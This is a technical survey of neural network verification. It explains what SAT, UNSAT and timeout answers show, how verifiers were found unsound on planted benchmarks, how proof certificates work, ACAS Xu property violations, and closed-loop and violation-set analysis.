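|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexample | The model violates the property | The program that ran the replay |
| Proof that none exists (UNSAT) | No permitted input violates the property, in the arithmetic that the verifier analysed | The whole search, or a separate proof checker |
| Timeout | Nothing about whether the property holds | – |
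| Failed heuristic search | The inputs tried do not violate the property | The program that ran the model on them |

A timeout is not even weak evidence of safety, because a solver can run out of time either on a difficult proof or on a violation that is hard to find. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check whether 45 collision-avoidance networks keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Those four may well stay below the limit too, but the timeouts don't show that they do.

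A verifier that runs out of time may still have proved part of the property. In the earlier branch-and-bound search, the verifier discarded the range from 0 to 0.5 before it found the violation at 0.75. If it had run out of time just after discarding that range, it would have proved the property for half the inputs but still returned "unknown".

If a heuristic search finds no counterexample, that is evidence against common violations, because the search would probably have found one. It is only weak evidence against rare violations, such as those planted in SoundnessBench.

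### One input at five distances

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the collision-avoidance networks. They chose five arbitrary inputs and asked whether the network's advice could change if each input number moved by at most δ. For one of the five, Reluplex gave these answers:

| δ | Answer | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SAT | 135 |
| 0.075 | SAT | 239 |
| 0.05 | SAT | 24 |
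| 0.025 | UNSAT | 609 |
| 0.01 | UNSAT | 57 |

The SAT and UNSAT answers don't conflict, because each δ defines a different property. The counterexample for 0.05 also lies inside the two larger ranges, so it refutes robustness there too. The proof for 0.025 also covers the smaller range of 0.01. Since that proof rules out any counterexample within 0.025, the one found for 0.05 must change at least one input number by more than 0.025. These results don't show whether the network is robust at 0.03 or 0.04.

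The results for one input also provide no information about other inputs. For three of the remaining four, Reluplex proved that no counterexample exists even at 0.1, which took about four hours in one case. For the last one, the advice first changes between 0.025 and 0.05. An engineer might have thought the network fragile after testing only the input in the table, or safe after testing only the three robust inputs.

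### Why UNSAT answers are harder to trust

Rerunning the model on a counterexample can confirm it even if the solver that found it has bugs. An UNSAT answer depends on every step of the search, since a single wrong bound can discard the only region that contains a violation. Reluplex's 41 proofs about distant aircraft involved about 1.5 million case splits. The solver worked in rounded arithmetic, so it measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. It produced nothing outsiders could use to check the result, and Katz and colleagues listed externally checkable proofs as future work.

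One valid counterexample is also enough to show that a version of a verifier is unsound. A verifier is sound only if every property it reports as proved is true, so a valid counterexample to any of those properties shows that it isn't. As with a model, one error doesn't show how many other answers are wrong.

### Verifiers that missed planted violations

Verifiers are difficult to test because often nobody knows the right answer to a hard query. In the 2023 competition, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a set of queries about vision transformers, a type of image-processing network, and no participant found a violation. The verifier Marabou reported proving every property in the set, but its answers were later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver it used.

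Zhou and colleagues designed SoundnessBench to expose such errors. For each planted counterexample, they took a random input with a random class label and changed every number in it by at least 98% of the permitted amount.

Making a network wrong at that point conflicts with making it right all around it, so the training uses two techniques to reconcile these aims. It stops increasing the wrong class's lead at that point once the lead reaches 0.01, because a larger lead makes the counterexample easier for an attack to find. It also uses the points that gradient attacks found in the last 300 rounds, not just the newest, because correcting the network at new points can undo earlier corrections.

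Each of the 26 networks began with ten planted counterexamples and ten ordinary inputs. The ordinary inputs keep developers from assuming that every query has a violation. The planted counterexample survived the final attacks in 206 queries, and any verifier that returns UNSAT for one of those queries is wrong.

| Verifier | Wrong UNSAT answers |
|---|---|
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on activations | 10 |
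| NeuralSAT, splitting on activations | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 |
| PyRAT | 0 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the software package they use to compute bounds. The bug affected average pooling, which slides a small window over an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. The package computed bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width, so when it moved by a different distance, the bounds were wrong and the package gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspected a fault in how their tool worked with the optimiser Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

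Agreement between verifiers can be weak evidence. With the pooling bug, two tools reported the same false result because they shared the code that caused it. The zeros in the table don't prove that PyRAT is sound, since a benchmark is a finite set of tests. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou also had fewer chances to err, because neither supported the vision transformers on which the 2023 version of Marabou made 19 of its 29 mistakes.

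### Networks built to be robust

SoundnessBench identifies verifiers that miss a violation. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verifiers can prove robustness when no violation exists. Its benchmark, VeriStress-GT, has 225 queries, and for most of them the network's construction guarantees robustness.

One of the nine constructions uses pairs of ReLUs that can't both be inactive. A minimal version has one input x, from −1 to 1, and outputs the larger of ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(−x + 0.1). The values inside the two ReLUs always add up to 0.2, so at least one is 0.1 or more and the output never falls below 0.1. But each ReLU outputs zero for some x, so a verifier that bounds them separately can't rule out an output of zero. The benchmark makes this harder with up to 128 pairs and 100 inputs.

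Another construction takes a small ReLU network and computes the exact minimum distance from a given input at which the predicted class can change. The query then uses a slightly smaller distance, such as 99.9% of that value, so the network is robust by only a small margin.

Troxell and colleagues gave five verifiers ten minutes per query. The correct answer was always UNSAT.

| Verifier | UNSAT | SAT (wrong) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
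|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The researchers attribute many of the wrong SAT answers to numerical tolerances. In such cases, a strict replay should show that the reported input is not a valid counterexample. A timeout here means that the property held but the verifier couldn't prove it in time. With an ordinary network, the engineer wouldn't know whether the property held.

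The researchers found a more dangerous error when they set the distance slightly above the exact one, so that a violation did exist. A classifier with three classes fails the robustness property if either the second or third class can overtake the correct one. One verifier, which the paper doesn't name, checked these classes in turn and appeared to return only the last result. If the second class could overtake the correct one but the third could not, it wrongly returned UNSAT. Its developers have fixed the error.

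Even answers treated as known may be unproven. For 22 of the 225 queries, which concern polynomial networks, the researchers searched numerically from 50 random starting points for an input at which the two classes tie, and kept the queries where they found none. A failed heuristic search doesn't prove robustness. α,β-CROWN later proved 16 of those 22 properties, so the other six labels rest on the search alone.

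### Proofs for UNSAT answers

An engineer can have a verifier produce a proof that a separate program can check, rather than rely on the verifier's reputation. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) developed the first method for producing such proofs in neural network verifiers and built it into Marabou. The method applies to solvers that use the simplex algorithm and split on ReLUs.

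The proof is a tree with the same shape as the search. Each branching point records a split on one ReLU, and each leaf holds a list of multipliers. If the checker multiplies the linear constraints by these numbers and adds them up, it gets a contradiction. For the property y ≤ 0.8 on the example network, the query is y > 0.8 and the tree has two leaves:

- **Second ReLU inactive:** y = x and x ≤ 0.75. With a multiplier of 1 for the inequality, the sum is y ≤ 0.75.
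- **Second ReLU active:** y = 3 − 3x and x ≥ 0.75. With a multiplier of 3, the sum is again y ≤ 0.75.

Both results contradict y > 0.8. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Once the solver has found them, the checker only has to multiply and add. The checker also confirms that the tree starts from the right query and that every split covers both cases.

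Isac and colleagues tested the method on 113 UNSAT answers about the collision-avoidance networks. The checker rejected 77 of the more than 1.46 million leaves in the proofs, and accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 answers. cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, then proved each rejected leaf UNSAT in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right, although some of its proofs were flawed. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, but the researchers had switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so the full slowdown may be larger.

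The size of UNSAT proofs is a greater problem. A single input proves a SAT answer, but an UNSAT proof tree can double in size with each further level of splits. A method that always gave short UNSAT proofs would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory, so nobody expects one soon. Existing proofs can still be shrunk, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports reductions of 37% to 82% in size and 30% to 88% in checking time.

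*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025) leaves the multipliers out. Its format lists only the combination of ReLU states at each leaf, so the whole proof for the example would be "second ReLU inactive, or second ReLU active". Many branch-and-bound verifiers can produce such a list with little extra work, whatever method they use to compute bounds. The checker re-solves the linear problem at each leaf. It has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for a leading verifier, and the researchers evaluated it on 400 problems with 16 networks. The checker depends on Gurobi to solve the linear problems correctly, so the researchers suggest running several solvers to guard against errors.

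Some verifiers first replace the network with a smaller approximation, and neither format covers this step. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a proof in two parts. One part proves the property for the smaller network, and the other proves that the smaller network allows every output the original can produce. The first part alone would not prove the property for the original network. They also expect this approach to make proofs smaller, but they left implementation and evaluation to future work.

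### What a proof checker still assumes

A proof lets the engineer trust the checker instead of the verifier, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, but that helps only if the checker is more reliable. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou and uses floating-point arithmetic. A team that included two of the method's original developers has since written another checker in Imandra, a system for proving theorems about programs, and proved that it accepts only correct certificates. The developers of the 800-line checker tested its core with a tool that explores the program's possible paths, but only to a limited depth.

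A proof may also cover less than the whole calculation. Marabou simplifies the query before it starts recording the proof, so the checker of Isac and colleagues would miss an error in that step. A checked proof about exact real numbers doesn't cover rounding in the deployed program. The checker also takes the query as given, so it can't detect that the engineer typed 0.8 where the specification required 0.72.

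## Whether a violation is a fault

After a replay confirms a violation, someone still has to decide whether it matters. It helps to distinguish violations from errors and failures. A violation is an output that breaks the postcondition for an input that meets the precondition. An error is an output that someone who knows the task would consider wrong. A failure is harm done by the system in which the model runs.

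The braking model violates the property by predicting a stopping distance of 51 metres at 80 km/h and 50 metres at 82 km/h. At least one of these predictions is an error, because a real car doesn't stop in a shorter distance from a higher speed. But the error may not cause a failure if the car's software adds 20 metres to every prediction before using it. Another model might predict 15 metres too little at every speed. A solver would find no violation, because the predictions still rise with speed as the property requires. But every prediction would be an error, and one of them might cause a crash.

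### Two properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check collision-avoidance networks for ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. The 45 networks could replace that table, and together they need less than 3 megabytes.

Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

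Property φ2 covers intruders that are far away and much slower than the system's own aircraft. It requires that "clear of conflict" never get the highest score, which marks the worst of the five options. Katz and colleagues checked φ2 on the 36 networks for which the previous advisory was a turn. Reluplex reported violations in 35 and proved the property for one.

The researchers nevertheless describe this behaviour as acceptable, which implies that the property was too strict and the networks were not at fault. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may receive another turn advisory even though the intruder is far away.

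Property φ8 applies to the one network used when the previous advisory was "weak left" and 100 seconds remain until the loss of vertical separation. It covers cases where the intruder is behind and to the right, flying in almost the same direction. The network should output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network output neither, and its output also differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

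The solver supplied the same kind of evidence both times, but the researchers gave up the property in one case and faulted the network in the other. They did so because they knew how the system treats a previous advisory and what the table contained, which the formulas left out. The table is itself an imperfect standard. Katz and colleagues note that a network can sometimes outperform it, because the network's output varies continuously while the table has discrete entries. A disagreement with the table is a reason to investigate, and an error is more likely if simulations also suggest one. Nobody showed that the φ8 counterexample would lead to a collision.

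### Testing the excuse

An explanation offered after a violation deserves some suspicion, since people can explain away almost anything. The explanation for φ2, a preference for the previous turn, accounts for why that turn beats "clear of conflict" but not why the other three turns do too. This hardly matters in practice, because the aircraft follows only the best-scoring advisory, whether "clear of conflict" comes second or last.

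Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) found in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* that two of the 35 networks don't violate φ2. Reluplex's counterexamples for them resulted from rounding, which the same researchers describe in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) as a bug. That leaves at most 33 violations among the 36 networks, but *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) gives 34 among all 45. If both counts are right, a tendency to repeat turns can't explain every violation, because at least one network violates φ2 even though its previous advisory was "clear of conflict".

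The formula has also changed as other researchers reused it. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes φ2 as requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the optimal action, so a network is unsafe when that advisory has the lowest score. This is nearly the reverse of the original. A network that sensibly outputs "clear of conflict" for a distant, slow intruder violates this version of the property.

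Other changes affect which networks a property covers. Katz and colleagues left three networks out of φ3 and φ4, which forbid "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and close. In those three, the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would keep their vertical separation for at least another minute, so the advisory could presumably still be right. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) applied φ1 to φ4 to all 45 networks, following later work by the original researchers. This is harmless in a contest between solvers, where a tool only has to decide the formula correctly, but the number of violations found is not a count of faults in the aircraft system.

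### Robustness counterexamples that are not errors

The local robustness property assumes that changing an image by no more than ε never changes the right answer. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows a handwritten 0 that already looks a little like a 6. α,β-CROWN found a nearby image that the network classifies as 6. This image does violate the property, but a person might well read it as a 6 too.

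To define when a counterexample is an error, they introduce an oracle, O, which stands for the expert. For any image it returns the set of labels that the expert would accept, because some images resemble more than one digit. Let x′ be the counterexample and N(x′) the label that the network gives it. Then:

- x′ is a true positive if N(x′) is not in O(x′);
- x′ is a false positive if N(x′) is in O(x′).

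A false positive in this sense is a violation that a replay confirms but whose output the expert doesn't regard as wrong. It differs from a spurious counterexample, which a replay would not confirm.

The experiments produced more than 5,000 counterexamples, too many for people to judge. Afzal and colleagues therefore replaced the expert with an ensemble of other classifiers, nine for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 13 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The ensemble accepts a label if at least three of the nine classifiers, or four of the 13, predict it. If no label gets enough votes, the threshold drops, and if that also fails, the ensemble uses the label with the highest confidence.

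The paper reports that the ensemble classified 6.9% of the MNIST counterexamples and 1.95% of the CIFAR-10 counterexamples as false positives. It presents these figures as results for the benchmarks, but they match only one network and one ε from each dataset. Over all the networks and values of ε it lists, the rates are 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10. The MNIST rate ranges from 2.8% to 8.8% across the six combinations of network and ε.

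The researchers then inspected the counterexamples for those two networks by eye:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the ensemble | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, errors according to people | 13 | 4 |
| False positives that the ensemble missed | 44 | 27 |
| False positives according to people | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper reports a manual false-positive rate of 12.86% for MNIST, but its counts give 79 false positives (48 − 13 + 44) out of 695, or 11.4%. Its true-positive rate of 88.63% also implies 11.4%.

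### Classifiers as judges

By these numbers, the ensemble is a poor substitute for a person. It found only 35 of the 79 false positives on MNIST and 8 of the 35 on CIFAR-10. Its nine classifiers did only modestly better than calling every counterexample an error. The ensemble disagreed with the people on 57 of the 695 MNIST counterexamples, compared with 79 for that simple rule. On CIFAR-10, it disagreed on 31, compared with 35.

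The mistakes in the other direction are more worrying. In 13 MNIST cases, the ensemble accepted an output that people considered wrong. This will usually mean that at least three of the nine classifiers made the same mistake as the network under test. Classifiers trained on the same data can easily share a weakness, and a verifier searches for the kind of unusual image that could expose it. People aren't a perfect standard either, since two people may disagree about whether a smudged digit is a 4 or a 9.

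Afzal and colleagues also used the ensemble to change the property. Let E(x) be the set of labels the ensemble accepts for the starting image x. The revised property requires N(x′) to be in E(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. If the ensemble accepts both 1 and 7 for the starting image, the verifier now has to find a nearby image for which some other digit scores at least as high as both. In one example, it found an image that the network classifies as 8.

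On the MNIST network inspected by eye, the verifier found 682 counterexamples to the revised property. People judged 22 of them to be false positives, a rate of 3.2%, down from 11.4%. The verifier proved the property for 307 images instead of 294, so only 13 images moved from violated to proved. The number of true positives rose from 616 to 660. For dozens of images, then, the first counterexample was harmless but a real error lay within the same distance. Dismissing one counterexample as a matter of opinion therefore doesn't show that the network has no real errors near that image.

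The revised property still relies on the ensemble, and it uses the labels for the starting image, not for the altered one. If three classifiers mislabel a clear 1 as a 7, the network can label every nearby image a 7 without violating the property.

### Inputs that cannot occur

Sometimes the output is plainly wrong but the input looks absurd. A precondition usually sets a separate range for each input variable, which allows every combination of values within those ranges, including ones that never occur. In a house-price model, for example, separate ranges for total floor area and living-room area can allow a living room larger than the house.

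Every violation of φ2 involves an odd kind of encounter, because of the property's precondition. The system's own aircraft must be flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, which is about the speed of sound, and the intruder at no more than 60 feet per second (66 km/h), which is too slow for most aeroplanes to stay in the air. The two must also be at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres) apart.

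The system uses the network for a previous advisory of "strong left" only if it has just issued that advisory. Whether it would ever issue "strong left" with a slow intruder 17 kilometres away depends on its earlier outputs, which φ2 doesn't mention. The solver can therefore return a counterexample for this network even if the system would never have issued that advisory in that situation.

The simplest remedy is to add known relationships to the precondition, such as a living room no larger than the house. In the earlier linear model, requiring x₁ ≤ x₂ removed every violation. Some relationships are hard to write down, though. For example, nobody has a formula for the set of images a camera can produce. An engineer could train a second model to recognise typical inputs and restrict the search to those it accepts. But then the solver has to handle both models, and the second model also makes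 mistakes.

### The risk of narrowing the precondition

Restricting the inputs changes the property but not the model. The example network satisfies y ≤ 0.72 if the precondition allows only x from 0 to 0.7. The proof does not cover x = 0.73, where the network still outputs 0.73, so the output will exceed the bound if that input ever arrives.

The reason for excluding an input therefore matters. A living room can't be larger than the house, so excluding inputs where it is loses nothing, provided nobody mistypes the data. Excluding inputs because they are rare, or because the training data contains none like them, is more dangerous. A model is most likely to be wrong where it had few training examples, which is why engineers distrust surrogate models there. A collision-avoidance system exists to deal with rare encounters, so an engineer who limits the search to ordinary flights may miss the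 errors that the verification was meant to find.

An UNSAT answer can look like progress when someone has narrowed the precondition after seeing a counterexample. One safeguard is to enforce the new precondition at runtime. A check in front of the model can send excluded inputs to simpler software, much like the input filter that Sato and colleagues built for tree ensembles. The proof then covers every input the model receives, although the fallback software needs its own justification. The excluded counterexamples are also worth keeping in case the system's operating conditions change.

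### Why single outputs are not enough

φ1 to φ10 are open-loop properties. They relate one input to one output and ignore what the output does to the world. In a closed loop, the model's output moves the aircraft or car, which changes the next input. A bad output leads to a failure only if the system can reach the state in which it occurs and can't recover afterwards.

Consider a car approaching a stopped lorry at 20 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. Once a second, a controller decides whether to brake or coast at the same speed.

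| Distance now | Distance after coasting for a second | Can the car still stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 105 m | 85 m | yes |
| 85 m | 65 m | yes |
| 65 m | 45 m | yes |
| 45 m | 25 m | no |

A car that coasts in any one of these four seconds and brakes in the others stops in time, but a car that coasts in all four will crash. The property "the car doesn't hit the lorry within the next second" holds in every row, so a verifier that checked only this property would find no violation. Conversely, a solver might report that the controller coasts when the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the lorry is 5 metres away. That output is an error, but a controller that brakes properly beforehand never brings the car into that state.

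For this reason, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed closed-loop properties for the ACAS Xu networks in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*. Such properties can address whether following the advisories keeps the aircraft apart, which φ2 leaves open.

### Control envelopes

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, found a way to get a closed-loop guarantee from open-loop checks. They start from a control envelope, a rule that states which actions are safe in each state but leaves the choice among them to the controller. For the car, with distance d and speed v, the envelope could be:

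- braking fully is always allowed;
- coasting for a second is allowed only if d − v > v²/10.

The term v²/10 is the stopping distance, so the car may coast only if it could still stop afterwards. If d > v²/10 now and the controller obeys the envelope, then d > v²/10 still holds a second later, and so on forever. Such a condition is called an invariant. Teuber and colleagues prove envelopes safe in differential dynamic logic, which can describe both a program's decisions and continuous motion. The proof covers unlimited time and doesn't involve the network.

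The network enters the analysis at the query, when the verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but for which the network outputs an action outside the envelope. If the result is UNSAT, the envelope's guarantee applies to the network for as long as the system runs, provided that the physical model is accurate.

This also justifies a narrower precondition. The verifier can exclude a car travelling at 20 metres per second with 5 metres to go, because a car that starts within the invariant and obeys the envelope provably never reaches that state.

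Most neural network verifiers accept only linear constraints, so they cannot directly handle the squared speed in the query. Teuber and colleagues replace each curve with straight-line approximations, pass the resulting queries to an ordinary verifier, and use an SMT solver to check the regions it returns against the exact formula.

They applied the method to networks for a vertical collision-avoidance system, which advises pilots to climb or descend. Each network has 270 ReLUs and covers one previous advisory. They considered intruders in level flight and left out "clear of conflict" advisories. Of the eight networks, only the two for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check, because the approximation alone gave spurious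 counterexamples. When the intruder could also climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for the two networks that had been safe with intruders in level flight.

Here, unlike in the usual case, a SAT answer is weaker than an UNSAT answer. An envelope may forbid some actions that would have turned out fine, so an action outside it is not automatically a failure. The researchers therefore followed individual cases to their outcomes. In one, the pilot has already been advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, and six seconds later the two aircraft come dangerously close. Within the model of the encounter, that counterexample is a violation, an error and a failure.

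Good average performance doesn't rule out such cases. Teuber and colleagues also trained a controller to steer an airship in the wind. It did very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because it couldn't handle certain unlikely gusts.

### What the rest of the loop contributes

Other tools analyse the loop directly. They begin with a set of starting states, compute a set that contains every state the system could reach in the next step, and repeat this up to a time limit. A counterexample is then a starting state and the run that follows from it. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four such tools on 12 benchmarks.

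One benchmark uses smaller networks for vertical collision avoidance. An intruder is about 130 feet below an aircraft that is descending towards its height, and the two will meet horizontally in 25 seconds. The network issues an advisory every second, and the pilot responds with one of several permitted accelerations. The vertical distance must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. Most tools can't consider every sequence of responses, so the organisers allowed two simplified pilots, one who always picks the middle acceleration and one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

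| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | property holds | property holds |
| 22.5 | property holds | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks pass with one pilot and fail with the other. An engineer has to decide what to expect of pilots before judging whether the networks are at fault. Even the proofs at 19.5 feet per second cover only two fixed ways of responding. A pilot who mixes them might receive different advisories and end up somewhere else.

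A violation here isn't a failure either. Sasaki and colleagues define a near mid-air collision as a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, but the property covers only height. When the property's ten seconds end, the aircraft are still 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so there may be time to recover.

Timing assumptions can also change the verdict on the same network and property. Another benchmark uses a network to control a pendulum, whose angle must stay within a given range from 0.5 seconds to 1 second after the start. Three tools modeled the network as updating its output every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies, and proved the property. The fourth, immrax, supports only continuous updates. With continuous updates, the pendulum is still outside the permitted range at 0.5 seconds, so the property fails.

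Closed-loop proofs remain hard to obtain, even though the networks in these benchmarks have at most about a thousand neurons. The approximation error can build up at every step until the tool has to return "unknown". No tool settled one spacecraft-docking benchmark, although simulations suggested that its controller works. Some tools succeeded only by narrowing the precondition. CORA proved that a controller balances a pole on a moving cart after shrinking the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states. For a small four-rotor drone, JuliaReach had to shrink the ranges of six starting values to a hundredth of their width, which leaves a trillionth of the original set. The other states were excluded because the tools were too imprecise to cover them, so the drone may well start in one of them.

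## How much of the input space fails

An engineer who accepts a counterexample as a real error usually wants to know how common such errors are. The violation set contains every input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition, and the violation rate is the fraction of permitted inputs in that set. In the example network, y ≤ 0.72 fails exactly when 0.72 < x < 0.76. This interval has length 0.04 and the permitted range has length 1, so the violation rate is 4%.

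The probability of failure in use is the chance that an input the model actually receives lies in the violation set. ("Failure" here means only that the output breaks the postcondition, whether or not any harm follows.) It depends on how often each input occurs:

| Inputs in use | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 4% |
| Always below 0.5 | 0% |
| Uniform from 0.7 to 0.8 | 40% |
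| Normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 | 0.9% |

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* suggests using the violation rate to estimate the probability of an unsafe action. The two are equal if every permitted input is equally likely, as in the first row, but real inputs rarely are.

The rate also depends on choices unrelated to the model's behaviour. If the precondition allowed x to run from 0 to 2, the violation set would stay the same and the rate would halve to 2%. If the engineer recorded x² instead of x, the violations would run from about 0.518 to 0.578, and the rate would be 5.9%. A violation rate therefore means little without the precondition and the scale of each input.

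### From one point to a region

A single point has zero volume, so one counterexample on its own adds nothing to the violation rate. To show that a whole region fails, the engineer needs another fact about the model, such as that a tree ensemble's output is constant within each box formed by its splits.

For a neural network, a bound on the slope can show that inputs near a counterexample also fail. If the counterexample violates the property by a margin m, and the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, every permitted input closer than m/L also fails. With m = 0.03 and L = 3, the counterexample at x = 0.75 shows that every permitted input strictly between 0.74 and 0.76 fails. The violations continue down to 0.72 because the slope on that side is only 1, but the method misses some of them because it assumes the steepest slope in both directions.

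With several inputs, the bound must allow for all of them changing at once. In the earlier linear model, y = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, moving both inputs by 0.1 can change the output by up to 0.5, so L is 5. The margin at the corner (1, 0) is also 0.5, so the model fails at every permitted point that differs from that corner by less than 0.1 in each input.

Finding a good slope bound for a network takes a separate calculation. The simplest approach is to add up the sizes of the weights as if every ReLU pushed the output in the same direction. For the example network this gives 1 + 4 = 5 instead of 3, which shrinks the guaranteed radius from 0.01 to 0.006. In a deep network the overestimates multiply from layer to layer, and the radius may become too small to be useful.

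Another approach is to hold the ReLU pattern fixed. At the counterexample x = 0.73, the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive. While this pattern holds, x is at most 0.75 and y = x, so its violations are exactly the inputs with 0.72 < x ≤ 0.75. In a larger network, each ReLU contributes one linear inequality and the negated postcondition contributes at least one more. Together they define a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and linear programming can find how far it extends in each input and where the margin is largest. This method works only for piecewise linear networks, and it misses violations with other patterns, such as those between 0.75 and 0.76.

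The engineer can also choose a box around the counterexample and use a verifier to try to prove that every input in it fails. This only requires negating the postcondition. For the box from 0.725 to 0.755, the verifier searches for an x that gives y ≤ 0.72. It returns UNSAT, so the whole box lies in the violation set, provided the verifier is sound.

### Growing a box around an adversarial image

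The hard part is choosing the box, especially for images, which have thousands of input numbers. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed a method called PARADE for this:

1. Attack the network many times near one image, and fit a box around the adversarial images found. This box usually contains some correctly classified images too.
2. Ask a verifier for a linear lower bound on the wrong class's lead over the other classes. If the bound is positive throughout the box, every image in it is adversarial, and the search ends.
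3. Otherwise, shrink the box enough to improve the bound by a set amount, while keeping the sum of its widths as large as possible. Then go back to step 2.

PARADE shrinks the box gradually because the verifier's bound becomes tighter as the box gets smaller. Cutting the box in one step to the part where the first bound is positive would discard many images that a later bound could prove adversarial.

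The researchers tried 194 pairs of an image and a wrong class, and counted a box as a success if it contained more than 1,000 images. PARADE succeeded in 193 cases, compared with 141 for a simpler method that shrinks every side by the same amount. On their largest network, which has about 62,000 neurons and classifies small colour photographs, the median box contained about 10^573 images and took around two minutes to find. They note that the method does not yet scale to the networks and larger images in common use, because the verifiers don't scale to them either.

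A proof covers every part of a region, including parts that sampling can miss. Dimitrov and colleagues also tested an older method that accepts a region if at least 90% of the images sampled from it are adversarial. The regions covered small rotations, changes of size and shears of handwritten digits. On average, 95.5% of the samples from the 24 accepted regions were adversarial. They then sampled only the corner closest to the original image, a box one tenth as wide in each direction. In 14 of the 24 regions, fewer than half the images sampled from that corner were adversarial, and in nine of those, none were. With three directions, the corner makes up a thousandth of the region, so it has almost no effect on the average.

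### Computing the complete violation set

Fixing the ReLU pattern gives one piece of the violation set, and repeating this for every pattern that can occur gives the complete set. Reachability tools do this by passing the whole input range through the network one layer at a time.

*Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that stores, for each piece, the part of the input range it came from and the linear formula that turns those inputs into the current layer's values. If a ReLU is active in one part of a piece and inactive in the rest, the tool cuts the piece in two. For the example network, it would cut the range from 0 to 1 at 0.75, where the second ReLU switches, and then find the violations in each piece as in the hand solution.

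In practice, a network has far fewer pieces than the 2^m possible combinations of states of its m ReLUs, especially if it has few inputs. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first hidden layer cuts the input range along a straight line, and 1,000 lines can divide a plane into at most 500,501 pieces. Yang and colleagues found 192,709 pieces in about 13 minutes for a network with two inputs and a single hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs. Their count includes pieces created by extra cuts they made to divide the work among processors.

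They also analysed the 45 collision-avoidance networks. Properties φ1 and φ2 have the same precondition, so the tool could use the same pieces for both. Computing the pieces and checking φ1 took almost nine hours for all the networks, and checking φ2 then took about four more minutes. The tool found that 39 of the 45 networks violate φ2. The violation set for one of these, network 1.2, consists of 104 polytopes.

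*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) represents each piece as a star set, which is a centre point plus a combination of directions, with linear limits on how far the piece extends along them. Passing a star set through a layer's weights takes little computation because it only transforms the centre and the directions. NNV's exact mode cuts star sets at the ReLUs and can return the complete violation set. Its approximate mode avoids the cuts by enclosing the possible values in a larger shape, so it can prove a property but has to test individual inputs to establish a violation.

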